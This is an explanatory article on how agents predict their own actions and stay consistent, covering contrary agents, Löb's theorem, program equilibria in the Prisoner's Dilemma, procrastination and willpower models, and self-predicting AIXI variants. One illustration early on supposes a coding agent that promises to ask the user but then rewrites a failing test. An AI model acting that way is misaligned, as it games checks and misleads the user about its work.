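# Self-prediction and self-consistency in AI agents: what an agent must know about itself to plan, commit and cooperate

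## What it means for an agent to predict itself and to be consistent about itself

An agent, in philosophy and computer science, is anything that chooses between actions: a person, a company, a chess program, a language model that runs commands on a computer. Many agents can also say what they will probably do tomorrow, and hold beliefs about what sort of agent they are. Philosophers, logicians and game theorists have studied both abilities, mostly in separate literatures. Several of their results suggest that an agent whose beliefs about itself never contradict each other must sometimes give up predicting what it will do. This is a problem because planning, keeping commitments and cooperating all seem to depend on such predictions. No theorem states the tradeoff in general. The evidence for it consists of theorems about particular kinds of agent, some measurements, and a good deal of argument.

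An agent makes a self-prediction when it states, before acting, which action it will take in a specified situation, or how likely it is to take that action. For example, a person might tell a friend, "If it rains on Saturday, I'll take the bus." Similarly, a user might ask a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs programs for a user) what it would do if a test kept failing. The agent might answer that it would stop and ask the user, or that it would do so nine times in ten. Either prediction can be checked against what the person or agent does when the situation arises.

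Self-consistency is the absence of contradiction among an agent's beliefs or statements about itself, and between these and what it does. In the logical sense, an agent is consistent if its beliefs about itself do not contradict one another. A commuter who believes that she takes the bus whenever it rains, but also remembers walking to work in last week's downpour, is inconsistent in this sense. In the behavioural sense, an agent is consistent if it gives the same account of itself every time and its conduct matches that account. A coding agent is inconsistent in this sense if it promises on Monday to stop and ask, then says on Tuesday that it would rewrite the test. It is also inconsistent if it promises every day to ask and then rewrites the test. The theorems below concern the logical sense. Researchers studying language models' reports about themselves can measure only the behavioural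 sense, because they cannot list a model's beliefs and check them for contradictions.

An agent can have one of these abilities without the other. An agent that answers "no idea" to every question about its future is consistent but predicts nothing. Another might predict its own behavior well in individual cases but hold a general belief, such as "flattery never works on me", that those correct predictions contradict. There is also a very simple agent that cannot have both abilities in full.

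### The contrary agent

Suppose an agent has two options, left and right, and it first predicts what it will do and then does the opposite. If it predicts left, it goes right, and if it predicts right, it goes left, so no definite prediction it makes can be correct.

It is easy to build an agent that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash and flashes the other. The box would need only a few lines of code and no randomness. Ismael traces the puzzle to a 1965 paper by the philosopher Michael Scriven, with a similar point in earlier work by Karl Popper. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes a physics experiment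 whose controller takes a prediction of the bit that the experiment will record and makes it record the opposite bit. The obstacle to prediction there comes from self-reference alone, not from quantum randomness.

A better predictor would also fail, because, as Ismael explains, the prediction is one of the causes of the thing predicted. An onlooker who knows how the box works and sees what prediction somebody else feeds into it can say exactly which light will flash. The box's own predictor has to predict what it will predict, revise its prediction accordingly, and start again. More information or a faster computer does not help. An onlooker can also keep a forecast secret from the system it describes, which an agent predicting itself cannot do.

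The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* presents the same structure as three assumptions that cannot all be true: one process always predicts accurately, another always does something other than what it is told it will do, and someone gives the second process the first's prediction of its behaviour. In the post's example, a machine predicts the behaviour of a rebel called Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he does not see the prediction. If he sees it, either the machine fails or Bob stops rebelling. Bob could also be his own prediction machine, in which case he is the contrary agent again.

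The contrary agent cannot commit itself to an answer and remain self-consistent. Suppose it predicts that it will go left. If it knows that it is contrary, it believes that it will go left, but it also believes that it has predicted left and always does the opposite of what it predicts, which implies that it will go right. Its beliefs about itself contradict one another, so it fails in the logical sense. If it does not know that it is contrary, its beliefs may be consistent, but it says "left" and then goes right, so it fails in the behavioural sense.

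A fixed point is a self-prediction that remains correct after the agent has reacted to it. Counting fixed points shows how unusual the contrary agent is:

| Agent | After predicting left | After predicting right | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (always goes left) | goes left | goes left | left |
| Compliant (does what it predicted) | goes left | goes right | left and right |
| Contrary (does the opposite) | goes right | goes left | none |

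The contrary agent's predictions are self-defeating because each one causes the agent to do something else, while the compliant agent's are self-fulfilling because each one causes the agent to do what it predicted. Self-fulfilling predictions create no conflict between self-prediction and self-consistency. Ismael imagines asking a machine, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever the machine displays is true. Ismael thinks ordinary decisions work in much this way. Deciding to go for a walk is a kind of prediction that helps bring the walk about, whereas "I'm going to be sick" only reports what is coming (the contrast is Elizabeth Anscombe's). The compliant agent cannot choose between predicting left and predicting right on accuracy alone, because either prediction would turn out correct. On Ismael's account, it is free to choose according to its preferences.

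### Five ways to stay consistent

An agent can have a good reason to do the opposite of what it predicts it will do. For example, a penalty taker who has let slip to the goalkeeper that she will shoot left has an excellent reason to shoot right. An agent in that position can still avoid contradicting itself in any of five ways. Four of them give up some self-prediction, and the fifth changes what the agent does.

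The agent can stay consistent by making no prediction, but then it must also avoid drawing an obvious inference about what it will do. Suppose it goes left whenever it has made no prediction, and knows this about itself. If it concludes "I have made no prediction, so I will go left", it has now made a prediction, and that prediction causes it to go right.

The agent can give odds. Suppose it announces a probability q of going left, and then goes left with probability 1 − q. Then q = 50% is exactly right. More generally, it is a theorem that if the true probability of going left varies continuously with the announced one, some announcement must be correct. On a plot of the true probability against the announced one, an unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Bob's reaction isn't continuous. In the blog post he refuses to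 do anything that he hears he will do with probability 50% or more, and does anything with a lower figure. If the announcement is 50%, the true probability is 0, and if it is 49%, the true probability is 1. Every announcement is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that behaves the same way. It asks an oracle (an idealised device that answers questions about programs) whether its own probability of printing 1 exceeds one half, and prints the opposite of what the answer suggests, so any fixed answer leads to a paradox. Odds therefore help only if the agent's behaviour varies continuously with them, or if some randomness enters at the threshold.

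An agent can predict a range for its own action instead of a single value. If an agent picks a number from 1 to 10 and avoids anything it has predicted, predicting "1 to 9" fails because the agent picks 10. Predicting "1 to 10" is always correct but gives no information about the choice. Ranges work better for agents that deviate only slightly from their predictions. A driver who always arrives ten minutes after the time she has announced may still be right if she says "between 8:00 and 8:30".

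A contrary agent can answer later. Ismael holds that agents in general cannot settle their beliefs about their own future until they have made their choices, so they naturally decide first and form the expectation afterwards. A contrary agent must wait until it can no longer react to its answer, and Ismael also insists that people can override a decision until the last second. An answer given after the act is no longer a self-prediction, and one given just before it may be correct but too late for anyone to plan around.

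Alternatively, the agent can stop being contrary. The blog post suggests that this may happen to self-predictors even if they don't choose it: if Bob cannot avoid forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, he will never act against that prediction. An agent that stops being contrary regains its fixed points, along with full self-prediction and full self-consistency. The disadvantage for a penalty taker is that she shoots where she said she would, so the goalkeeper knows where to go.

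### What a theory can prove about itself

The contrary agent has a close analogue in mathematical logic, where the results are more precise. A formal theory consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms that a computer could recognise, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction or, equivalently, if it does not prove ⊥, which stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1.

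Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, so we can code them as numbers. A claim about proofs then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA's language can express. □P means that P is provable in the theory under discussion, here PA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □P from "PA proves P", which is a statement people make about PA from outside. □P is a sentence in PA's own language, so it can appear as a line in one of PA's proofs.

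Results about provability bear on agents because, as the logician Raymond Smullyan observed, there is "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them (discussed in Ahrenbach, 2024). If □P is read as "I believe P", for an agent that believes everything it can derive, theorems about provability become theorems about logical self-consistency. The theorems are solid, but real agents do not derive everything they could, so each application to a real agent needs its own justification.

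By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols, PA does not prove ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not". The same is true of any consistent theory that contains PA and has recognisable axioms. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that such a proof would not have been reassuring, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that asserts its own consistency.

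In 1955 Martin Löb proved a stronger result, now called Löb's theorem. If PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P"), then PA also proves P. PA therefore proves this implication only for sentences it already proves. This is surprising because the implication seems to be the least a theory could assert about its own proofs.

The proof uses three facts about □. If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. PA proves that if an implication and its first half are both provable, then so is its second half. PA also proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that the sentence is provable. Now assume that PA proves □P → P.

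1. A construction of Gödel's supplies a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", or □S → P.
2. Suppose that S is provable. Then □S → P is provable, by step 1, and □S is provable, by the third fact. So P is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that PA proves □S → □P.
3. By assumption PA proves □P → P. Joining the two, PA proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so PA proves S.
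5. Then PA also proves □S, by the first fact, and with step 3 it proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove ⊥.

The compliant and the contrary agent both have proof-based versions, which are programs that choose an action by searching for proofs about themselves or their opponents. Let L be the sentence "this agent goes left". A compliant proof-based agent goes left if it finds a PA proof of L, and right otherwise. PA can verify this from the agent's code, so PA proves □L → L, and by Löb's theorem PA proves L. The agent finds the proof and goes left. The earlier compliant agent had two fixed points and nothing to select one of them, but here Löb's theorem determines which action the agent takes.

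A contrary version of this agent goes right if it finds a PA proof of L, and left otherwise. If PA proved L, the agent would find the proof and go right, and PA would also prove that it goes right, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove L, and the agent goes left. L is therefore true but unprovable in PA. This is an example of the first of the five ways out, making no prediction.

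PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can make the prediction that PA cannot. PA already proves that if PA is consistent, then L is not provable in PA, so PA+1 proves that the agent goes left. The prediction does no harm because the agent searches only PA proofs and never reacts to it, just as it would not react to an onlooker's secret forecast. PA+1 has the same limitation one level up, since it cannot prove its own consistency. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a case where the difference between the theories matters in practice. If a program always outputs D, PA can prove that it does, but PA cannot prove that PA contains no proof of the opposite, which PA+1 can.

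These agents are idealised, since a search through all possible proofs never ends if there is nothing to find. If the length of the proofs is capped, the contrary agent always halts. PA then proves that the agent goes left, by checking the finished search line by line, but this proof is longer than any the agent looked at, so the agent can't find it before acting.

Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, applies Löb's theorem to a person's own mathematical beliefs. Assume that a computer could list those beliefs and that they are consistent with PA. Then the set of everything that follows from them in PA cannot contain the statement that the set is consistent. Schwarz first concluded that nobody can consistently believe that their own mathematical beliefs are consistent. In April 2026 a commenter objected that someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 could believe that their mathematical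 beliefs are consistent, because this belief need not take the form of the arithmetical sentence that the theorem is about. Schwarz conceded the gap, so the result about the set of consequences stands, but what it implies about believers remains open to argument.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Self-knowledge becomes a practical matter when agents deal with one another, and the standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs used here are those in the documentation of Axelrod, a software library for running tournaments of the game:

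| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | 1 each |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997, last revised October 2025).

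In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program can read the other player's program and then picks an action. A program might never finish, so *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) either admits only programs that are sure to halt or assigns a default action, such as defecting, to those that don't. The paper also gives programs access to their own code, but notes that they don't need it, because standard tricks let a program reproduce its own text.

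Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined a program equilibrium as a pair of submitted programs from which neither player gains by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game whose moves are programs. Tennenholtz proved that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both sides cooperate, using a program that compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Howard and McAfee had already described programs of this kind, as Barasz and colleagues acknowledge. Tennenholtz also proved that some program equilibrium gives any combination of expected payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what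 the others cannot stop it from getting, which is 1 in this game.

Letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. The problem of the contrary agent can also arise between two players. If one program copies the other's move and the other does the opposite of the first's, no pair of actions satisfies both. If each copies the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing in the programs determines which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that programs written to work out each other's move and do the opposite may loop forever. Tennenholtz's program avoids these problems because it only compares the programs' texts and does not predict their moves.

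### Four views

One view is that an agent must be able to forecast its own actions, because its later plans depend on what it does first. Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention is a leading source for this view. James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend the narrower claim that an agent can at least assign probabilities to acts it is still considering. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny even that, holding that an agent should not forecast the choice it is making. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives them some support by observing that an agent that knows what it will do has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else. Barasz and colleagues think that proofs about one's own decision rule are enough, and their main example is FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Others hold that approximate self-knowledge is enough, including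 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, whose logical induction assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the same view and relies on reflective oracles, devices that may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

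## The view that an agent must be able to forecast its own actions

What an agent should do now often depends on what it will do later. For example, entering a marathon makes sense only for somebody who will train for it. On this view, an agent cannot plan, keep commitments or cooperate well unless it can predict its own actions. Philosophers have defended the view in work on planning, economists in work on willpower, and a group at Google in work on cooperation between similar agents. The economists and the Google group also prove theorems about idealised agents. The view is about self-prediction, and it involves self-consistency only in the behavioural sense.

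### Planning

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, from a 1986 paper by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor asks the professor to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. He is able to do this, but if he accepts, he will put the work off and never finish it. That is worse than declining because, as Zimmerman (2010), in *Actualism and possibilism*, says of a similar case, the editor of a reviewer who declines can at least ask someone else. Some invented payoffs make the problem concrete:

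| What the professor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 6 |
| Accepts and never writes it | 0 |

Actualists hold that he should decline, because what would actually happen if he declined (6) is better than what would actually happen if he accepted (0). Possibilists hold that he should accept, because accepting is the first part of the best course open to him, which is to accept and write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as being about whether an agent's obligations depend at all on how it would freely act.

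Possibilism gives advice that will predictably lead to the worst outcome, while actualism seems to demand the impossible. Under actualism, the professor ought to say no if the question is whether to accept, but he ought to accept and write if the question is whether to do that, since it is worth 10. He cannot both say no and accept. Jackson and Pargetter agreed that both claims follow. Their reply, which appears in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that the professor ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that reason would disappear, and he would have done everything he ought. On their account the two answers belong to two questions with different sets of options, a point that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also takes from them. The reply removes the contradiction, but it doesn't much help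 a professor who won't in fact write.

Actualism is a claim about what the professor would do, whether or not he knows it, so it does not by itself show that he needs a forecast. That depends on what he should decide given what he can know about himself. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* addresses this question. One answer, which White attributes to Jackson's later work, is to compare the options by expected value. If the professor thinks he will write the review with probability p, accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so he should accept if p is above 60%. He therefore needs some forecast, but it can be a poor one. If the true probability is 40% and he guesses 10%, he still correctly declines.

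Some philosophers think it is wrong to make such a forecast at all. Berislav Marušić argues that a person who predicts what they will do, when it is up to them, avoids a decision they ought to be making. In White's main counterexample, you would like to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel once she is on the line. White thinks you should probably send an email instead. By doing so, you admit that no resolution you make now will settle how you speak later, without denying that you would be responsible for the cruelty. The better-known objection to self-prediction, from Spohn and Levi, concerns the choice an agent is currently making, so it doesn't apply to a forecast of what you would say once the call had begun.

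White does not accept every use of such forecasts, however. In one case, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he reasons that he may as well do it tonight, when it would impress some popular people. He may be right in expected-value terms, since a betrayal with a benefit is better than the same betrayal without one, but he is using his own disloyalty as an opportunity. The person who sends the email is still trying to spare her mother's feelings, which is also the reason for making a kind call, whereas Pierre is acting on a reason that his duty to his friend already outweighed.

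White turns this into a rule, the anti-opportunism constraint. An agent that expects to fail may choose the second-best course, but only for reasons that don't also count in favour of the second-best course over the best one. Suppose the professor's 6 points for declining consist of 4 for the review that someone else will write and 2 for the free evenings, which he would otherwise spend at his desk whether or not he produced anything. The free evenings count against writing the review as well as against failing to write it, so White's rule excludes them. That leaves 4 points for declining, and he should accept if p is above 40%. A professor who gives himself even odds of writing the review may decline on the expected-value approach but must accept on White's. He still needs the forecast under White's rule, but the rule restricts what he may infer from it.

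### Commitment

The professor's forecast concerned laziness. Economists have studied a more systematic reason for abandoning plans, which is that preferences change as a reward gets closer. Suppose an agent counts any future reward at half its value, however distant it is. Next week it can take a reward worth 6, or it can wait one more week for one worth 10. Today it values these at 3 and 5, so it plans to wait. When next week arrives, the 6 is immediate and counts in full, while the 10 still counts as 5, so the agent takes the 6.

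Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what an agent that foresees such a reversal should do. It could precommit by making the later choice impossible to change. If it can't precommit, it should choose the best plan among those it will follow through, which Strotz called consistent planning. In this example, an agent that foresees taking the 6 would accept a locked account that returns anything above 6 in two weeks, so it would give up almost 4 of the 10 units for the lock. An agent that expects to wait sees no reason to give up anything for one. Strotz also showed that, without further assumptions, plans need no revision only if the agent discounts exponentially, meaning that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Economists later found a fault in the treatment of the agent that foresees its reversals, and came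 to model each period's self as a separate player in a game.

In consistent planning, an agent takes its later selves' behaviour as given. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that forecasting this behaviour can also change it. People who must choose repeatedly between a small early reward and a larger late one don't know what they will do in future, and their best evidence is what they have done before. Today's choice is therefore evidence about all the later ones. Ainslie saw willpower as a recursive form of this self-prediction. A person resists the early reward today because giving in would lower their expectation of resisting tomorrow, which would make resisting less worthwhile.

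Suppose the agent faces the choice above five times, once now and four times later. If it considers each choice separately, it takes the 6 now, because waiting is worth only 5. But if it expects its later choices to match this one, taking the 6 is worth 6 now plus 3 for each of the four later choices, or 18 in total. Waiting is worth 5 for each of the five choices, or 25 in total, so the agent waits.

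Kirby and Guastello tested something close to this. They first found, for each participant, a pair of sums that produced a reversal of preference. Then they offered the smaller sum immediately or the larger one in six days, and truthfully told participants that they would get the same offer four more times, ten days apart, and could choose freely each time. Under these conditions, 33% of participants switched to waiting. When the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of the later ones, 46% switched, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. When participants had to make all five choices at once, 84% switched. Expecting the choice to recur had some effect, but committing to all five choices at once had a much larger one.

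Ainslie did not clearly explain why one lapse should make the next more likely. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, give a reason and prove its consequences. In their model, people don't know how strong their will is, and they later remember only what they did, not how strong the temptation felt. The model has two periods, such as Saturday and Sunday, each with a morning and an afternoon. The following example applies it to a smoker, with invented numbers.

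1. Each morning the smoker can light up at once, which is worth 2, or try to abstain. Immediate pleasure counts double in the morning, so the 2 feels like 4.
2. If he tries to abstain, the afternoon brings a craving. Holding out costs him 4 at the time and is worth 10 later, for a net 6. Giving in during the afternoon is worth 3 later.
3. The craving feels worse than it is. It feels like a cost of 5 if his will is strong and 7.5 if it is weak. Holding out brings 7 more later than giving in does, so if the day stood alone, a strong-willed smoker would hold out and a weak-willed one would give in.
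4. On Sunday there is no further day to protect, so both types do exactly that. On Sunday morning, a smoker who gives himself probability r of being strong-willed expects 6r + 3(1 − r) from trying. This beats the 4 of lighting up only if r is above one third.
5. On Saturday afternoon, a weak-willed smoker who began the day at r = 50% can gain 0.5 by giving in. But suppose there is an 80% chance that he will remember the lapse on Sunday. If he remembers it, he will conclude that he is weak and not even try, and he will get 2 on Sunday instead of 3. The expected loss is 0.8, so he holds out.

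If he remembered lapses only 40% of the time, the expected loss would be 0.4 and he would give in. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, in their model, a weak-willed agent is more likely to resist temptation if it starts out more confident and remembers its lapses better. They suggest this is why recording one's drinking or putting household money in labelled envelopes helps, even though neither restricts what anyone can do.

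The same mechanism can produce too much restraint. When holding out is harder on some days than others, a sensible rule would allow exceptions on very bad days. But an agent that doubts its willpower may worry that it will later read an exception as a lapse. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a strong-willed agent may then hold out when the harm outweighs the benefit, and they use this to explain miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. External control can also be harmful, because a child whose strict parents force them to behave well learns nothing about their own willpower and may later trust it too little to test it. These results are all theorems about the model, and Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation is what makes personal rules work. They cite Kirby and Guastello as support for a closely related effect.

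### Cooperation with a similar agent

Ainslie's dieter treats today's choice as evidence about tomorrow's. An agent can also treat its choice as evidence about what another agent will do, if the two are similar enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most detailed theory of this kind.

The theory builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions by planning over an unlimited future. It predicts what it will observe after each possible action, but not its own actions. In 2023 Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts both. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to histories. Self-AIXI keeps a weighted list of the policies it might be following, uses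 the list to predict its own future behaviour, and picks the action that has the best expected outcome if it then behaves as predicted.

Self-AIXI plans only one step ahead, but it gradually learns to predict that it will also plan one step ahead in future. Adding one more step of planning to that prediction gives it the equivalent of two steps, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that, under additional assumptions, Self-AIXI's choices become as good as those of an agent that plans over an unlimited future, so an accurate self-model can replace a great deal of planning.

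Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so its own actions tell it nothing about anyone else. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two. Their agent considers hypotheses called universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's own next action as well as for its next observation. If h is the history so far and w(λ | h) is the weight the agent gives universe λ, its prediction of its own action a is

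ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h),

where the sum runs over all the universes. Once it has acted, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

After acting, the agent gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to take that action, and it uses the new weights to predict what it will observe next. It can run the same calculation for each option before choosing. If many of the universes it considers contain another agent that behaves as it does, supposing that it will cooperate raises the probability it assigns to the other agent cooperating too.

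Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two such agents with identical starting beliefs. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent gives any weight to future rounds, so the threat of retaliation can't explain cooperation. Each starts with some probability that the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same list. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when the probability of a copy is above one half.

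Suppose that probability starts at 25%. Both agents defect in the first round. Each sees that the other did the same, which an exact copy was certain to do but an independent agent was not. If half of the independent policies would have defected, the probability of a copy rises to 40%. They defect again, and if a quarter of the independent policies would have defected twice, it rises to 57%. Both cooperate from the third round on. If they had started with too low a probability, they would have kept defecting forever. If a tenth of independent policies would defect in every round, the starting probability has to be above about 9%. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the starting probability should be high, because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than a universe with two different agents, and simpler universes deserve more weight. The theorems don't depend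 on this argument.

Causal decision theorists deny that an agent should use its own action as evidence in this way. They point out that the two agents choose separately, so one agent's cooperation doesn't cause the other's. Whatever the copy does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent facing an exact copy can expect 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, because the copy will do the same. Both calculations are correct, but the theorists disagree about whether an agent should hold the other's action fixed when comparing its options. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theory, partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because the predictive models now used in AI estimate the kind of conditional probability it relies on. Their results show what an evidential agent would do but don't establish that it would be right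 to do so.

The convergence results depend on what the paper calls the grain-of-truth condition, which requires the agent to give some positive probability to the universe it is actually in, including its own actual way of behaving. This is hard to arrange because the agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs. Adding its current policy to its list of hypotheses changes those beliefs, which may change its policy to one that is still not on the list. The list must already contain the policy that an agent with that list would follow, which makes the list a fixed point. AIXI cannot satisfy the condition when it meets another AIXI, because its hypotheses are all computable in a weak sense and AIXI itself is not. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that do satisfy it, using reflective oracles and a related device of their own.

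If the condition holds, the agent's predictions of its own actions and observations converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. In repeated games where all agents can see each other's moves, such agents also approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, they approach a stronger equilibrium in which they also agree on what would happen if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation between copies is an equilibrium of this stronger kind, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

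Other results in the same paper weaken the case for self-prediction. The fully optimal version of the agent does not use its prediction ρ(a | h) when it plans, because it works out the consequences of every possible policy directly. Only agents that plan a limited number of steps, as Self-AIXI does, need the prediction to cover the remaining steps. Self-prediction is in that sense a substitute for unlimited planning, though every real agent needs some substitute. Cooperation does not strictly depend on self-prediction either. Meulemans and colleagues describe a second agent that has no model of itself but suspects that its environment copies its moves. It learns to cooperate under nearly the same conditions. Its belief is false, because its move does not cause the other agent's, but nothing it observes will correct it.

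The guarantees also become much weaker outside simple repeated games. When agents don't know their rewards in advance, any fixed set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. An agent might wrongly believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never changes and never finds out that it was wrong. It may forecast its own actions perfectly and still be wrong about the results of actions it doesn't take.

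### When an accurate forecast is not enough

An agent may also predict its own actions correctly and still be unable to make a commitment that anyone believes. Bennett (2026) argues this in *No Selves, No Consciousness* with a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. Without trust, both get 0. If the first player trusts and the second honours the trust, both get 1. But the second player gets more than 1 by exploiting the trust, which leaves the first with less than 0. Both can predict that the second player would exploit the trust, so the first doesn't trust, and both get 0 even though the second player's self-prediction is accurate.

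Bennett then lets the second player give up c of its payoff to visibly remove its own option to exploit the first. If c is less than 1, there is an equilibrium in which the second player does this and the first player trusts it, leaving the second with 1 − c and the first with 1. In simulations with randomly generated payoffs, free promises produced no trust. Binding moves, which remove the option to exploit, produced trust in 44% of cases when the relationship lasted one round and 95% when it lasted five. In a variant where some players always kept their word, promises produced trust in 63% of one-round cases, but binding moves did better when the relationship lasted two or more rounds. These figures come from computed equilibria and don't measure how people or AI systems behave.

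The result suggests that self-prediction is not enough for commitment, but it does not show that self-prediction is unnecessary. The second player has a reason to give something up to make the binding move only because it expects that it would otherwise exploit the first player. Strotz's saver likewise pays for a locked account because she foresees taking the money early. Both also need something external to hold them to the plan.

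A correct forecast can also make an agent behave worse. White's example is Patty, who is trying to give up smoking and has an almost full packet of cigarettes left. She knows that most attempts fail, so she keeps the packet to save herself $10 when she starts again. Having cigarettes in the house makes it more likely that she will. The anti-opportunism constraint doesn't rule out her reasoning, because saving money doesn't conflict with giving up smoking. White suggests that people should perhaps give less weight to what they would lose by failing when an action, such as throwing the packet away, makes success more likely. But White is not sure that this further rule is needed. Giving up for good is worth far more than $10, so ordinary expected value may already favour throwing the packet away, even if doing so improves her chances only slightly.

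Bénabou and Tirole's model raises a more serious difficulty, because the smoker in it does better when he doesn't know that his will is weak. He held out on Saturday because he still had a reputation with himself to lose. With the numbers used above, he gets 6 on Saturday for holding out and 3 on Sunday for trying and then giving in, a total of 9. If he knows from the start that his will is weak, he correctly predicts that he would give in on Saturday afternoon. Trying is then worth 3, less than the 4 that smoking seems worth in the morning, so he smokes on both days and gets 4 in total.

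An agent that knows its own willpower can also keep to a personal rule if the choices go on forever, because it expects a single lapse to end all its future restraint. Bénabou and Tirole decided against this approach because it allows infinitely many rules with no way to choose among them, and because an agent that has just lapsed has good reason to forgive itself and start again. If the agent foresees this, the threat of losing all future restraint no longer deters it.

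## The view that an agent should not forecast the choice it is making

Spohn and Levi object only to an agent forecasting the choice it is making now, so their objection does not cover Professor Procrastinate's forecast about the weeks of writing ahead of him. Spohn was already defending this view in the 1970s, and Levi's slogan for it is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Decades later, people designing proof-based agents ran into the related problem that a program able to prove what it will do may reason badly about its alternatives. The philosophers offer arguments about self-prediction, while the results about programs are theorems that also involve logical self-consistency.

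In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) separates two versions of the claim. Suppose a diner is choosing between red wine and white. On the weak thesis, she cannot give either option a probability of 0 or 1 while she is choosing. On the strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, she cannot give them any probabilities at all, so she cannot think it 70% likely that she will order red. Her companion can still make that estimate, and she could have made it herself before she began choosing.

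The strong thesis also rules out assigning probabilities to anything the agent believes depends on its choice. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he thinks she is 30% likely to worry, he is committed to a 30% chance of going to Iraq. A looser connection can also commit him to a probability of going. Suppose he thinks she is 80% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq, 20% likely if he goes to Italy, and 50% likely overall. Then his probability of going to Iraq must be (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 50%. The strong thesis therefore doesn't allow him to assign a probability to his wife worrying while he deliberates.

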